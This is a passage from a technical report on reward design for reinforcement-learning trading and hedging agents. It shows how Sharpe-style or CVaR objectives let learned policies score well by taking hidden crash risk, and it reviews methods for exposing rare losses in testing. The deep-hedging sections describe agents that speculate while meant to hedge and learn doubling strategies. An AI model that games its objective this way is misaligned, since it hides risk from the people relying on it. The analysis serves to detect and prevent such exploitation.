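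In the upper rows, the reward peaks at a profit of *B*/*A*, here 2 dollars, and then declines, so a gain of 4 dollars earns the same reward as no gain at all. Larger gains raise both the mean and the standard deviation, and beyond some point the effect of the standard deviation is stronger. An agent with this reward therefore has a reason to give up its largest gains, which it can do profitably by selling them to someone else, for instance through call options.

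Researchers still use the differential Sharpe ratio as an objective. *Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2024) describes earlier work that chose portfolio weights to maximize it, using recent returns and a few indicators of market volatility.

### The strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio

Goetzmann and colleagues worked out what human fund managers would do if they maximized the Sharpe ratio perfectly, and the same question applies to an agent. They began with a clearly good strategy, in which an imaginary analyst knows in advance which firms in each industry will do better than the rest, buys the better half and bets against the other half. With US data for 1981 to 1999, a portfolio that combined all the industries gained between 46% and 101% every year, but its Sharpe ratio was only 4.26 because the size of the gains varied. The analyst for utilities never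 gained less than 33% in a year, yet had a ratio of 2.54.

A manager can therefore raise the ratio by trading away unusually high returns, and the derivation shows what to take in exchange. Suppose the market can end the period in several states. State *i* has true probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, and investors can trade a claim that pays out if it occurs. The prices of these claims imply *risk-neutral* probabilities *p̂<sub>i</sub>*, at which every price would be fair. Because people pay extra for protection against crashes, *p̂<sub>i</sub>* is typically higher than *p<sub>i</sub>* in a crash and lower in a boom.

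Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the strategy's return above the risk-free rate in state *i*. Leverage does not change the Sharpe ratio, so the manager can fix the average at some value *x̄* and look for the smallest variance:

$$\min_x\ \sum_i p_i x_i^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i x_i=\bar x,\quad \sum_i \hat p_i x_i=0$$

The last condition makes sure that the manager pays market prices for the position. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero for each *x<sub>i</sub>*, and using the two conditions to find the constants, gives

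$$x_i^*=\bar x+\gamma\left(1-\frac{\hat p_i}{p_i}\right),\qquad \gamma=\frac{\bar x}{\sum_i \hat p_i^2/p_i-1}$$

The ratio *p̂<sub>i</sub>*/*p<sub>i</sub>* cannot fall below zero, so the return cannot exceed *x̄* + γ, but the losses have no similar limit. The more the market overprices protection against a state, the more the strategy loses when that state occurs.

A small example with invented probabilities and an average return of 1% shows the pattern.

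| State | True probability | Probability implied by prices | Return of the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 1% | 3% | −46.6% |
| Normal | 79% | 79% | +1.0% |
| Boom | 20% | 18% | +3.4% |

The strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio in this market makes money in 99 periods out of 100 and loses almost half of the capital in the other one.

Goetzmann and colleagues then calculated the effect for a stock index with an expected return of 15% a year, a volatility of 15% and an interest rate of 5%. The index has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.631, and the strategy with the highest possible ratio has 0.748. Judged by the ratio alone, this improvement is equivalent to an extra return of 1.97 percentage points a year, although the manager has no forecasting skill. The strategy beats the index when the index returns between about −4% and 25%, and does worse outside that range. Its skewness is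 −2.66, against 0.46 for the index, so its extreme outcomes are mostly losses. Its kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is 17.8, against 3.4 for the index and 3 for a normal distribution.

A manager can get most of the improvement by selling two kinds of ordinary option. For every unit of the index, the manager sells 2.58 puts with a strike 12% below the current level and 0.77 calls with a strike 12% above it, which raises the ratio to 0.743. According to the payoff formula, the portfolio is worth nothing if the index falls by about 37%, and a larger fall leaves the manager in debt. Under the model, the chance of such a year is less than one in 20,000, but the S&P 500 fell by 38% in 2008.

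Past results can add another incentive. Suppose a manager is 40% of the way through the period over which investors will measure the Sharpe ratio, past returns had a standard deviation of 15%, and the best strategy available has a ratio of 0.6. If past returns averaged 14% above the risk-free rate, a formula that Goetzmann and colleagues derive shows that the manager would maximize the ratio for the whole period by aiming for an excess return of about 8% from then on. If they averaged only 2%, the best target is about 30%, which requires a standard deviation of 50%. If the average was negative, the manager would do best by using as much leverage as possible. By the same logic, an agent whose reward is its Sharpe ratio over a whole episode would gain from raising its bets after a bad start.

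Whether the best strategy has a fat left tail depends on the distribution of returns. For an index with a *log-Laplace* distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the one in the main example, the ratio *p̂<sub>i</sub>*/*p<sub>i</sub>* has an upper limit, and the best strategy removes both tails. The incentive to seek crash risk is also weak over short periods. In the main example, the best possible improvement is only 1.4% for monthly returns, compared with 19% for annual returns. An agent that knows the true probabilities and has a monthly Sharpe reward therefore gains little by seeking crash risk, unless option sellers earn a premium that this calculation leaves out. The incentive is much stronger for an agent trained on data from calm periods.

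### Two put sellers and a proposed replacement

Integral Investment Management, a hedge fund in Dallas, claimed in 1998 to have the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry. Goetzmann and colleagues, citing a 2002 *Wall Street Journal* report, attribute the high ratio partly to sales of put options on US stock indices. The fund's manager reportedly told investors to expect returns of 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the underlying stocks fell by more than 30%. One investor, the Art Institute of Chicago, lost nearly $43 million.

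The economist Andrew Lo had made the same point in 2001 with a hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners, that only sold puts on the S&P 500 with strikes about 7% below the market. With prices from January 1992 to December 1999, the fund lost money in only 6 of 96 months and had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.94, compared with 0.98 for the index. The strategy needs no skill, though its record resembles that of a very skilled manager, and the period contains no crash like that of 1987. Neither fund used a learned policy, but both show how well this kind of exposure can score on the Sharpe ratio, which many learned policies are trained on.

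In 2007 Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch proposed a replacement, the *manipulation-proof performance measure*. They wanted a score that a manager without special information could not expect to raise by moving away from a benchmark portfolio. For *T* periods, each lasting Δ*t* years, it is

$$\Theta=\frac{1}{(1-\rho)\,\Delta t}\,\ln\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1+r_t}{1+r_{f,t}}\right]^{1-\rho}\right)$$

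where *r<sub>t</sub>* is the return in period *t*, *r<sub>f,t</sub>* is the risk-free rate and ρ sets the aversion to risk, usually between 2 and 4. With ρ = 3, the formula averages the inverse square of each period's growth. Losing half of the capital makes that term 4, and losing all of it makes the term infinite.

The table applies the measure to one unit of the milder one-in-1,000 trade, with no interest, 250 trading days a year and ρ = 3.

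| Capital behind the trade | Average return per year | Sharpe ratio | Manipulation-proof measure | Same measure with no bad day in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.25% | 0.50 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| $1,000 | 12.5% | 0.50 | −12.6% | 25% |
| $500 | 25% | 0.50 | −∞ | 50% |

Unlike the Sharpe ratio, this measure depends on how large the loss is relative to the capital. Under it, the trade is acceptable for a well-funded account but not for one that would lose half its money on a bad day, so the measure accounts for the risk of ruin. A manager can't inflate the score by rearranging known risks, but a sample without a crash can still inflate it. In the last column, the score rises with the size of the bet, just as average profit does.

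### What trained hedging policies do

The results so far show which strategies score well, but not whether training finds them. The most direct evidence on whether it does comes from François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?* They studied deep hedging, in which a neural network learns to offset an option's risk by trading. The standard alternative is delta hedging. An option's *delta* is the change in its price when the stock price rises by 1 dollar, and a delta hedger holds that number of shares.

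Their starting point was a 2024 claim by Horikawa and Nakagawa about *complete* markets, where a trader can reproduce an option's payout exactly by trading the stock. Think of the network's position as a delta hedge plus an extra position, the *overlay*. In a complete market the delta hedge covers the payout exactly, so any profit or loss left at the end comes from the overlay. Training the network to minimize the risk of the final result then amounts to searching for the overlay with the lowest risk. If the chosen risk measure rates some overlay as safer than doing nothing, the network should adopt it:

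$$\rho\left(-V_T\right)<0$$

Here *V<sub>T</sub>* is the overlay's final value, starting from no capital, and ρ is the risk measure. An overlay that meets this condition is called a *statistical arbitrage*. Despite the name, it can lose money, because the condition only requires it to look safe as measured by ρ.

Real markets are not complete, so François and colleagues tested the claim in a simulated market where exact replication is impossible. They used a GARCH model, in which volatility changes from day to day:

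$$\sigma_{t+1}^2=\omega+\sigma_t^2\left(a+g\,\mathbb{1}_{\{\epsilon_t<0\}}\right)\epsilon_t^2+b\,\sigma_t^2$$

The shock ε<sub>t</sub> follows a normal distribution. The constants, estimated from S&P 500 returns for 2016 to 2020, are *a* = 0.11, *g* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.78. A negative shock therefore adds almost three times as much to the next day's variance as a positive one of the same size.

Each agent sold a call option for 3.16 dollars on a stock that cost 100 dollars. The option had a strike price of 100 dollars and expired after 63 trading days, about three months. Every day the agent chose how many shares to hold, and it could borrow up to 100 dollars. Training used 400,000 simulated price paths, and the final test used another 100,000.

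Each agent's objective was to minimize the CVaR of the final loss, and the agents differed only in the CVaR level, which ranged from 1% to 95%. At the 1% level, CVaR averages the worst 99% of outcomes. This is almost the ordinary average, so gains count nearly as much as losses.

| CVaR level in training | Overlay's average profit | Overlay's risk at the same CVaR level | Rank correlation with the delta hedge |
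|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.372 | −1.306 | −0.270 |
| 5% | 1.372 | −1.167 | −0.271 |
| 10% | 1.371 | −1.038 | −0.272 |
| 20% | 1.371 | −0.807 | −0.273 |
| 50% | 1.370 | 0.071 | −0.273 |
| 85% | −0.039 | 1.208 | 0.939 |
| 90% | −0.225 | 1.599 | 0.963 |
| 95% | −0.369 | 2.121 | 0.969 |

At the 50% level and below, the agents' positions were almost unrelated to the delta hedge. The agents had largely replaced hedging with a speculative overlay that earned about $1.37 on average, 43% of the option's price, but had a very fat left tail. At the 85% level and above, the agents followed the delta hedge closely and adjusted it in ways that reduced risk. The agent at the 95% level cut the average of the worst 5% of losses from about $3.22 to $3.10, and its overlay lost money on average.

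The formal definition of statistical arbitrage can miss speculative overlays. The overlay of the agent at the 50% level had a risk of 0.071, just above zero, so it was not a statistical arbitrage, yet it earned the same average profit as the overlays that were. François and colleagues note that, for this reason, an earlier proposal to remove statistical arbitrages from the simulated market before training may fail to prevent speculation.

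The paper does not describe the speculative positions in detail, but they can probably be inferred from its numbers. With $3.16 and a credit limit of $100, an agent can buy about 1.03 shares. The simulated stock rose by about 15% a year on average, while borrowing cost 2.66%. If all five agents bought as many shares as they could, their average profits would be nearly identical and their positions would be unrelated to the delta hedge, as in the table. Owning a share while owing a call on it has the same payoff pattern as selling a put. On this reading, the agents were in effect selling puts instead of hedging, and only the credit limit stopped them from buying more shares.

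The experiment is strong evidence that the choice of risk measure can determine whether a learned policy hedges or speculates. However, it covers only one option in one simulated market, where normally distributed shocks make extreme days rarer than in real markets. François and colleagues did not test any level between 50% and 85%, so the point where behavior changes is unknown, and it probably depends on the stock's average return.

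#### A later experiment without speculation

Agents in a richer market did not speculate in this way. In *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) trained agents to hedge a 63-day straddle with shares and a longer-dated call option. Their simulator reproduced the joint behavior of the S&P 500 and its option prices from 1996 to 2020. The training objectives included the 95% CVaR and a *semi-squared error*, which averages squared losses and counts gains as zero.

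Each agent was compared with delta-gamma hedging, which uses an option to offset both small and large price moves. The overlay's risk was positive in every case, between 1.58 and 1.88. The agents also did not hold more of the hedging option when it offered a higher expected return, with correlations between −0.001 and −0.006.

This supports the view that an objective focused on large losses can keep a policy on its task, but the evidence is weaker for the semi-squared error. That measure is an average of squares, so it can never be negative, and no strategy could count as a statistical arbitrage under it. Only the CVaR result tests the definition. For the semi-squared error, the better evidence is the distributions of the overlays' profits, which were centered on zero or shifted toward losses.

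The agents also trained with an extra penalty, which applied whenever the hedging portfolio fell short of the straddle's value by more than the initial investment at any time before expiry. François and colleagues added it because their earlier work had shown that hedging policies can learn doubling strategies, which an objective based only on the final result allows. The experiment therefore shows that CVaR and the penalty together prevented speculation, but not whether CVaR alone would have done so.

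#### Counting only losses

Another way to stop an agent from chasing gains is to give it no credit for them. Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, tested such a reward on real S&P 500 option prices. The agents owned a call option and hedged it by selling the index short. With *X* as the day's profit in scaled units, the reward was

$$r=0.3-20\,\max(-X,0)$$

The reward is 0.3 for every profitable day, whatever the profit, and falls in direct proportion to the size of any loss. Large losses get no extra weight per dollar, so one loss of 500 dollars counts the same as 500 losses of 1 dollar. An agent would therefore prefer losing 500 dollars once in 1,000 days, which averages 0.50 dollars a day, to losing 0.60 dollars every day.

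Zernikov trained a new agent for each test year from 2015 to 2023, using only earlier data. In every year, the agents sold less of the index on average than the standard Black-Scholes delta hedge. This shifted the risk to different market conditions but did not remove it. The largest share of the standard hedge's losses, 42%, came on days when the index and the call rose while implied volatility fell. For the agents, the largest share, 41%, came on days when all three fell.

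The policy significantly reduced the variance of losing outcomes in seven of nine years. The average of the worst 5% of outcomes was better than under the standard hedge in every year, but the difference was significant at the 5% level only in 2021. The correction the agents had learned worked in most years but left them less protected in a falling market. In 2022, when the index fell by almost 20%, they did significantly worse than the standard hedge on the reward they had trained on. The index and the call fell together on 55% of days, and on those days the agents' short positions recovered 92% of the call's losses, compared with about 101% for the standard hedge.

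### Composite rewards

Some developers combine several measures in the hope that one will cover what another misses. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, propose a weighted sum of four terms:

$$\mathcal{R}=w_1R_{\mathrm{ann}}-w_2\,\sigma_{\mathrm{down}}+w_3D_{\mathrm{ret}}+w_4T_{\mathrm{ry}}$$

Two of the terms depend on *beta*, which measures how strongly a portfolio tends to move with the market.

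| Term | What it measures | Extra weight on rare large losses |
|---|---|---|
| *R*<sub>ann</sub> | Annualized return | Only through compounding |
| σ<sub>down</sub> | Downside deviation: the square root of the average squared loss | Yes, because it squares each loss |
| *D*<sub>ret</sub> | Average return above a benchmark, divided by beta | No |
| *T*<sub>ry</sub> | Treynor ratio: annualized return above the risk-free rate, divided by beta | No |

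Downside deviation is the only term designed to respond to the tail, and its effect depends heavily on how the terms are scaled. Suppose a $50,000 account holds one unit of the milder one-in-1,000 trade. Its annualized return is about 0.25%, and its downside deviation is about 0.03% because the formula annualizes the return but leaves the deviation on a daily scale. With equal weights, the return term is eight times as large as the penalty, so the agent should take the trade. Doubling the position roughly doubles both terms, so the agent should also increase it. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that users may rescale the terms, and in this example users would have to do so for the penalty to deter the trade.

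The two terms that use beta can make the problem worse. In a sample without a bad day, the trade earns its dollar whatever the market does, so its beta is close to zero and its Treynor ratio is very large. Goetzmann and colleagues pointed out that a manager can make the Treynor ratio as large as desired by reducing beta. Srivastava and colleagues keep their terms bounded by assuming that beta stays well above zero, typically between 0.3 and 3. That assumption is reasonable for a portfolio of ordinary shares, but not for an agent that can sell options far from the current price.

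Their tests used a handful of large US stocks. On Nvidia, their agent's largest fall from a peak was 8%, while competing algorithms fell by up to 15%. On Broadcom, it returned 36.4% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 1.04. They describe training agents with many different weights, but don't report results for each setting or a comparison with the same agent trained on a single measure. The good results could therefore have come from the downside term, another term or the choice of stocks.

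Srivastava and colleagues leave a differential Sharpe term and adjustments based on tail-risk measures to future work. The Sharpe term would give the agent another incentive to sell its largest gains. A tail-risk term is more promising, provided the training data contain a large loss.

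## Why training and backtests rarely show the loss

Suppose a trade has a bad day with probability 0.001, independently of other days. The chance that a record of *n* days contains no bad day is 0.999 to the power *n*.

| Length of the record | Chance of no bad day |
|---|---|
| 250 days (1 trading year) | 78% |
| 1,000 days (4 years) | 37% |
| 2,500 days (10 years) | 8% |
| 3,000 days (12 years) | 5% |

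A developer therefore needs about 12 years of data for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad day, but many backtests of learned policies cover one to three years.

In real markets, bad days also tend to come in bursts, which makes long calm periods more common. If bad days come five at a time, with a burst starting on one day in 5,000, their long-run frequency is still one in 1,000. But the chance of a year with no bad days rises from 78% to 95%, and the chance of a decade with none rises from 8% to 61%.

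### What a clean record rules out

A clean record still provides some information, because a very high loss rate would probably have produced a loss. To find the highest rate *p* that is reasonably consistent with *n* clean days, set the chance of such a record to 5% and solve for *p*:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons as a reminder that an operation without complications so far may still be dangerous. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact formula and also use it in reverse to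 calculate how many patients a trial needs.

After 250 clean days, the upper bound is 1.2% a day, about 12 times the true rate in the example. The bound covers only how often the loss happens, not how large it is. Suppose the trade gains 1 dollar on every good day. Only if a bad day costs less than about 83 dollars does a clean year support the claim that the trade makes money on average. If a bad day costs 1,500 dollars, the developer would need about 4,500 clean days, or 18 years, to support that claim.

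Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the upper bound as the probability of a loss can lead to poor decisions later. For instance, a trader who did so after one year without the 1,500-dollar loss would pay up to 18 dollars a day to insure against it, although it costs only 1.50 dollars a day on average.

They recommend starting from a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what is known about the rate before the data arrive. The choice of prior matters a lot when the record is clean. For example, the milder trade has a loss of 500 dollars. After 250 clean days, a uniform prior, which treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, gives an estimated rate of 0.40%, so the trade appears to lose about 1 dollar a day. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice when there is no prior information, gives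 0.20%, and the trade breaks even. A trader who also counts one crash in 1,000 earlier days of a similar market gets 0.08% and an average profit of 0.60 dollars a day. The backtest is the same in all three cases, so the decision depends on information from outside it.

### Choosing the best backtest

Developers usually test many policies and keep the best. Suppose they test 100 policies for 250 days, and each holds the one-in-1,000 trade in a different market, so that the bad days are independent. About 78 will make money every day. The other 22 or so will show a large loss, and the developers will probably discard them, even though all 100 are equally risky.

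Developers can end up selecting a risky policy even if only a few of the candidates are risky. Suppose 95 of 100 policies earn a safe 0.70 dollars a day and the other 5 hold the risky trade, which earns 1 dollar on good days. The chance that at least one of the five goes a year without the large loss is 99.95%, so developers who choose the policy with the highest profit will almost certainly choose a risky one.

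The result changes if all five policies trade in the same market and the same crash would hit them all. There is then a 78% chance that all the risky policies look flawless and a 22% chance that none do. Testing more policies on the same year of data doesn't change these odds, because the year either contains the crash or doesn't.

There is direct evidence that selection inflates the results of learned trading policies. In *Seed Sensitivity and Risk Efficiency in PPO-Based Portfolio Allocation*, Djomo Goimba (2026) trained the same agent five times to divide money among five large US technology-oriented stocks. The runs differed only in the *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Total returns over 412 test days from July 2024 to March 2026 ranged from −11.4% to 132.6%. The best run had a Sharpe ratio of 1.78, but the average across all five was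 0.79, which was lower than the ratio for any of the four simple strategies in the comparison.

A developer who reported only the best run would overstate the average return by 84 percentage points. Checking each run's largest fall from a peak would not have revealed this overstatement, since it was between 28.6% and 32.5% in every run. The average run also had 96% of its money in a single stock at some point. The experiment shows that luck can decide which policy looks best, but not that the best run had a hidden exposure to a crash. With only five runs, the size of luck's effect is uncertain.

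### The peso problem

Economists use the term *peso problem* for a sample that lacks a rare event people had good reason to expect. Mexico kept its currency at 12.5 pesos to the dollar from 1954 until it devalued the peso in August 1976. For much of that time, peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits. The extra interest could have been compensation for the risk of a devaluation, but anyone who studied only the data from before the devaluation could have concluded that investors were passing up an easy profit.

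Suppose, with invented numbers, that peso deposits pay an extra 4% a year and that the peso has a 10% chance each year of a 40% devaluation. The extra interest exactly covers the average loss. But 20 years can pass without a devaluation 12% of the time, and in such a sample the deposits appear to earn an extra 4% a year for no risk.

A sample that misses rare large losses can mislead an economist about whether markets set sensible prices. It can also lead a trading agent to increase a position because it looks profitable. Goetzmann and colleagues suggest that selection may create the same problem wherever investors reward managers for high Sharpe ratios, since this can favor crash risk.

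### Rare losses during training

A simulator can produce far more data than any market has. François and colleagues trained their hedging agents on 400,000 simulated paths, of which about 400 belong to the worst 0.1%. But training usually processes data in batches. A batch of 1,000 paths contains, on average, one path from the worst 0.1%, and 37% of such batches contain none.

#### Noisy updates

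The earlier policy with one adjustable number, θ, opens the trade with probability 0.5. If the true loss is 1,500 dollars, the average update is −0.125, so training should make the trade less likely. In a batch of 1,000 days, the trade is open on about 500, and the number of bad days among them determines the update.

| Bad days with the trade open | Share of batches | Approximate update |
|---|---|---|
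| 0 | 61% | +0.25 |
| 1 | 30% | −0.50 |
| 2 or more | 9% | −1.25 or lower |

Most batches therefore push the policy toward a trade that loses money. Rare, large pushes in the other direction outweigh these, so small steps over many batches still lead to the right result. For 95% of batches to push in the right direction, each would need about 50,000 days of data, or 200 trading years.

Developers often limit the size of each update to keep training stable, and this can reverse the result. With a limit of 0.25, the 61% of batches without a bad day still contribute +0.25 each, but the remaining 39% contribute only −0.25 each. The average update becomes about +0.05, and the agent learns to take the trade. This can happen even if the reward includes the full loss.

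An objective that concentrates on the worst outcomes relies on even fewer observations. *EX-DRL* (Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in *distributional* reinforcement learning, where the agent estimates the whole distribution of outcomes instead of only the average. Developers often represent the distribution by a set of quantiles, the values below which given shares of outcomes fall. Estimates of extreme quantiles depend on very few observations, so the VaR and CVaR calculated from them are unreliable. Using more quantiles would describe the tail in finer detail, but it would also add parameters, require more computation and increase the risk of overfitting.

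#### Unstable value estimates

Methods such as Q-learning choose actions by their estimated values, and a single large loss can distort these estimates. After each step, the agent updates its estimate *Q* for the action it took:

$$Q\leftarrow Q+\alpha\,(R+\gamma Q'-Q)$$

Here *R* is the reward, *Q′* is the estimated value of the best action in the next state, γ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves.

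Suppose α is 0.1 and, for simplicity, the agent ignores later rewards (γ = 0). Its estimate for the one-in-1,000 trade starts at 1 dollar. A loss of 1,500 dollars lowers the estimate to about −149 dollars. Each good day with the trade open then moves it a tenth of the way back to 1 dollar, so it turns positive again after 48 such days.

In the meantime, the agent does nothing, which has a value of 0, and opens the trade only to explore. If it explores on 5% of days, the recovery takes about 960 days. The agent then trades every day until the next bad day, on average 1,000 days later. It keeps alternating between the two behaviors, and its estimate of the trade's value is almost never close to the true average of −0.501 dollars.

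In *Exploiting Distributional Temporal Difference Learning to Deal with Tail Risk*, Bossaerts, Huang and Yadav (2020) tested how fat-tailed rewards affect this kind of learning. Their task had two states, which can represent economic conditions, and two actions, which can represent investments. In each state, one action had an average reward of 2.0 and the other 1.5, and the better action differed between the states. The agent's choices did not affect which state came next.

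The researchers drew the random part of the reward from a normal distribution, a very fat-tailed *t* distribution, or daily S&P 500 returns for 1970 to 2019. For each version, the agent played the task 100 times, with 200 episodes of 100 steps per play, and explored only during the first 10 episodes. The table gives the share of plays in which the agent had the best policy at the end of every episode after those 10. "Standard" is the update rule above, and "modified" is the researchers' own method.

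| Random part of the reward | Standard | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 67% | 100% |
| Fat-tailed *t* distribution | 1% | 80% |
| S&P 500 daily returns | 42% | 100% |

This test is strict because a whole play counts as a failure if the agent has the wrong policy at the end of even one episode. The standard agent had the right policy at the end of 99% of episodes with S&P 500 returns, so its mistakes there were brief, but only about 55% with the *t* distribution.

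The modified method keeps a record of past rewards for each action and estimates their average separately from the value of the next state. With S&P 500 returns, this separation alone raised the success rate to 100%. With the *t* distribution, the agent also needed a different estimate of the average, which gives each reward *R<sub>i</sub>* the weight

$$w_i=\frac{(v+1)\,s^2}{v\,s^2+(R_i-\bar x)^2}$$

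where *x̄* is the current estimate of the average, *s* measures the spread of the rewards, and *v* sets how fat the tails are. The weight falls quickly as a reward gets further from the average.

That helps in this task because the *t* distribution is symmetric and both actions have equally large outliers, so an extreme reward is weak evidence of which action is better. In the one-in-1,000 trade, however, the outlier is the reason to avoid the trade. If ordinary profits vary by about 1 dollar, a 1,500-dollar loss gets less than two millionths of the weight of a typical profit, and the estimated average is about +1 dollar. Learning would be stable, but the agent would learn to take a trade it should avoid.

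Bossaerts and colleagues also tested a distributional method that records values in a histogram from −30 to 30. It did poorly in all three versions of the task, and they attribute this to the fixed range. In a trading agent, such a range would cut off any loss beyond its lower end, much as clipping does.

#### Lost memories of bad episodes

Even an agent that has learned to avoid a loss can lose the examples it learned from. Many Q-learning agents store recent experience in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it. When the buffer is full, new experience replaces the oldest. Once an agent stops taking a dangerous action, safe episodes gradually replace the bad ones in its buffer.

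*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates the problem with a simple game. A player moves left or right on a hill and earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. A good policy only has to turn back before the edge. A neural network trained by Q-learning soon learned to do this, but with further training it switched to always moving toward the edge and fell off again. A larger penalty for falling does not solve the problem, because the penalty disappears along with the episode from the buffer of past experience used for training.

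Sampling the catastrophic states more often during training did not help either. The successful method kept a separate, permanent store of the states that came shortly before each catastrophe. A second network learned from this store to predict danger, and training penalized the agent in proportion to the predicted danger. On the hill, every agent with this addition stopped falling within 14 runs. In the video game Seaquest, however, the agents scored more points but had about as many catastrophes as before.

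The hill resembles a trade whose profit rises with the size of the position until a crash wipes out the account. This comparison is an inference, since Lipton and colleagues did not test trading agents. An agent that trains repeatedly on the same historical data has some protection, because if it relapses, it will lose money the next time it reaches the crash. The separate store can preserve the memory of a catastrophic loss only if at least one has occurred.

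#### Data without the event

More training does not help if the data source cannot produce the loss. Malekzadeh and colleagues trained their agents in a simulator where the stock price follows a Brownian motion, which never jumps. If daily volatility is 1%, a 10% fall in a day is a move of ten standard deviations, and a million simulated paths of 30 days each would contain about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ such falls on average. Chen and colleagues' options agent also did not learn crash protection in a simulator without crashes. The same problem arises with historical data from a single calm period, however often the agent trains on it.

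### Ways to find the loss

If the simulator can produce the loss but rarely does, developers can change how they sample from it. Engineers and statisticians use several such methods to estimate the probability of rare failures.

#### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes rare events common in the simulation and then corrects for this in the calculation. It has three steps:

1. Choose a sampling distribution *q* in which the dangerous events are more probable than under the simulator's normal distribution *p*.
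2. Draw *n* scenarios *X<sub>i</sub>* from *q* and record the policy's result *f*(*X<sub>i</sub>*) in each.
3. Multiply each result by the ratio of the scenario's normal probability to its sampling probability, and take the average:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(X_i)}{q(X_i)}\,f(X_i)$$

For the trade with a 1,500-dollar loss, a developer could simulate 100 days and give each a 50% chance of being bad. A bad day then gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and a good day gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. With 50 days of each kind, the estimated average profit is

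$$\frac{50\times1.998\times1-50\times0.002\times1{,}500}{100}=-0.501$$

which is the correct value. In practice, the split would not be exactly even, and the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.25 dollars. Ordinary sampling would need about 36,000 days for the same precision.

The same weights can correct training updates. In a batch of 1,000 days sampled this way, about 250 would be bad days with the trade open, and nearly every batch would push the policy in the right direction.

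The method takes the probability of 0.001 from the simulator and does not check it against the real market. It also depends on a good choice of *q*. If *q* produces crashes but almost never a slow decline, a policy that doubles its losing positions may look safe until one rare sample with a very large weight changes the estimate.

#### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* estimates the probability of a loss that builds up over many steps. The developer defines intermediate levels on the way to the loss, such as falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the account. The simulation starts with ordinary paths and keeps those that reach the first level. It then makes many copies of each path from the point where the path crossed that level, and continues the copies with new random moves. This repeats at each level, and the estimated probability of the loss is the product of the fractions of paths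 that get through at each stage.

The doubling strategy described earlier has a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing all ten rounds. Out of 1,000 simulated games, about 31 lose the first five rounds. The developer copies these until there are 1,000 again and plays them on from round six, and about 31 lose all ten rounds. The estimated chance of losing all ten is 0.031 × 0.031, or about 1 in 1,000. This takes 1,000 full games and 1,000 half games, while ordinary simulation would need about 32,000 games to produce 31 ruined accounts.

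Splitting works poorly for the put seller if the price falls by half overnight, because the price skips the intermediate levels at which splitting would copy the path. Importance sampling is better for such jumps.

#### Adversarial search

A developer can also search directly for situations in which a policy fails. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), an influential early example from the AI company DeepMind, tested agents that drove a simulated car and agents that kept a simulated human body standing. An agent failed if its car hit a wall or its body fell.

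Failures of the fully trained agents were too rare to learn from. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the typical standing agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. The researchers therefore used data from earlier in training, when the agents failed more often. They trained a network on these data to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

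| Task | Median episodes to find a failure, random testing | Median episodes, adversarial search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 |

The search alone finds failures but doesn't measure how often they happen. To estimate that, the researchers combined the predictions with importance sampling. This reduced the number of episodes needed to estimate the standing agent's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, from 510,000 to 15,000.

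The researchers also compared 50 versions of the standing agent. Random testing could not rank 36 of them because they never failed. The method based on predicted failures picked a version more than three times as reliable as a random choice from those 36 would be on average. Choosing among these agents closely resembles choosing among trading policies with flawless backtests, except that the researchers could run more episodes.

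Researchers testing self-driving cars have since extended such searches beyond starting conditions to how other road users behave during the test. In Go, trained opponents have found ways to beat programs that were stronger than any human. Both results suggest that a system can perform well on average and still fail in ways that ordinary testing misses.

The DeepMind method may need changes before it works for trading. It assumes that earlier versions of an agent fail more often than the final one and in similar ways. But if exposure grows during training, early versions of a trading policy may lose less in a crash than the final one. The search is easier in trading in one respect, because the size of a loss shows how close it is to a disaster. Uesato and colleagues had only a yes-or-no signal, which is why they rejected some older methods, including a relative of multilevel splitting.

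#### Testing only on extreme scenarios

The most direct way to find these losses is to run the policy only on extreme scenarios. A developer might simulate a million market paths, rank them by the largest fall in the index, and test the policy on the worst 1,000. The developer could also replay historical crashes, such as those of 1987, 2008 and March 2020. Reporting the results for these paths separately shows differences that an overall average can hide. If one policy loses 500 dollars more than another on the worst 0.1% of paths but earns 50 cents more on all the rest, their averages are almost the same.

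A 2026 comparison of two hedging policies, described in a later section, tested them separately on ordinary and extreme paths. A stress loss is even simpler to calculate, because it revalues the current positions under an assumed extreme move and needs no simulated path.

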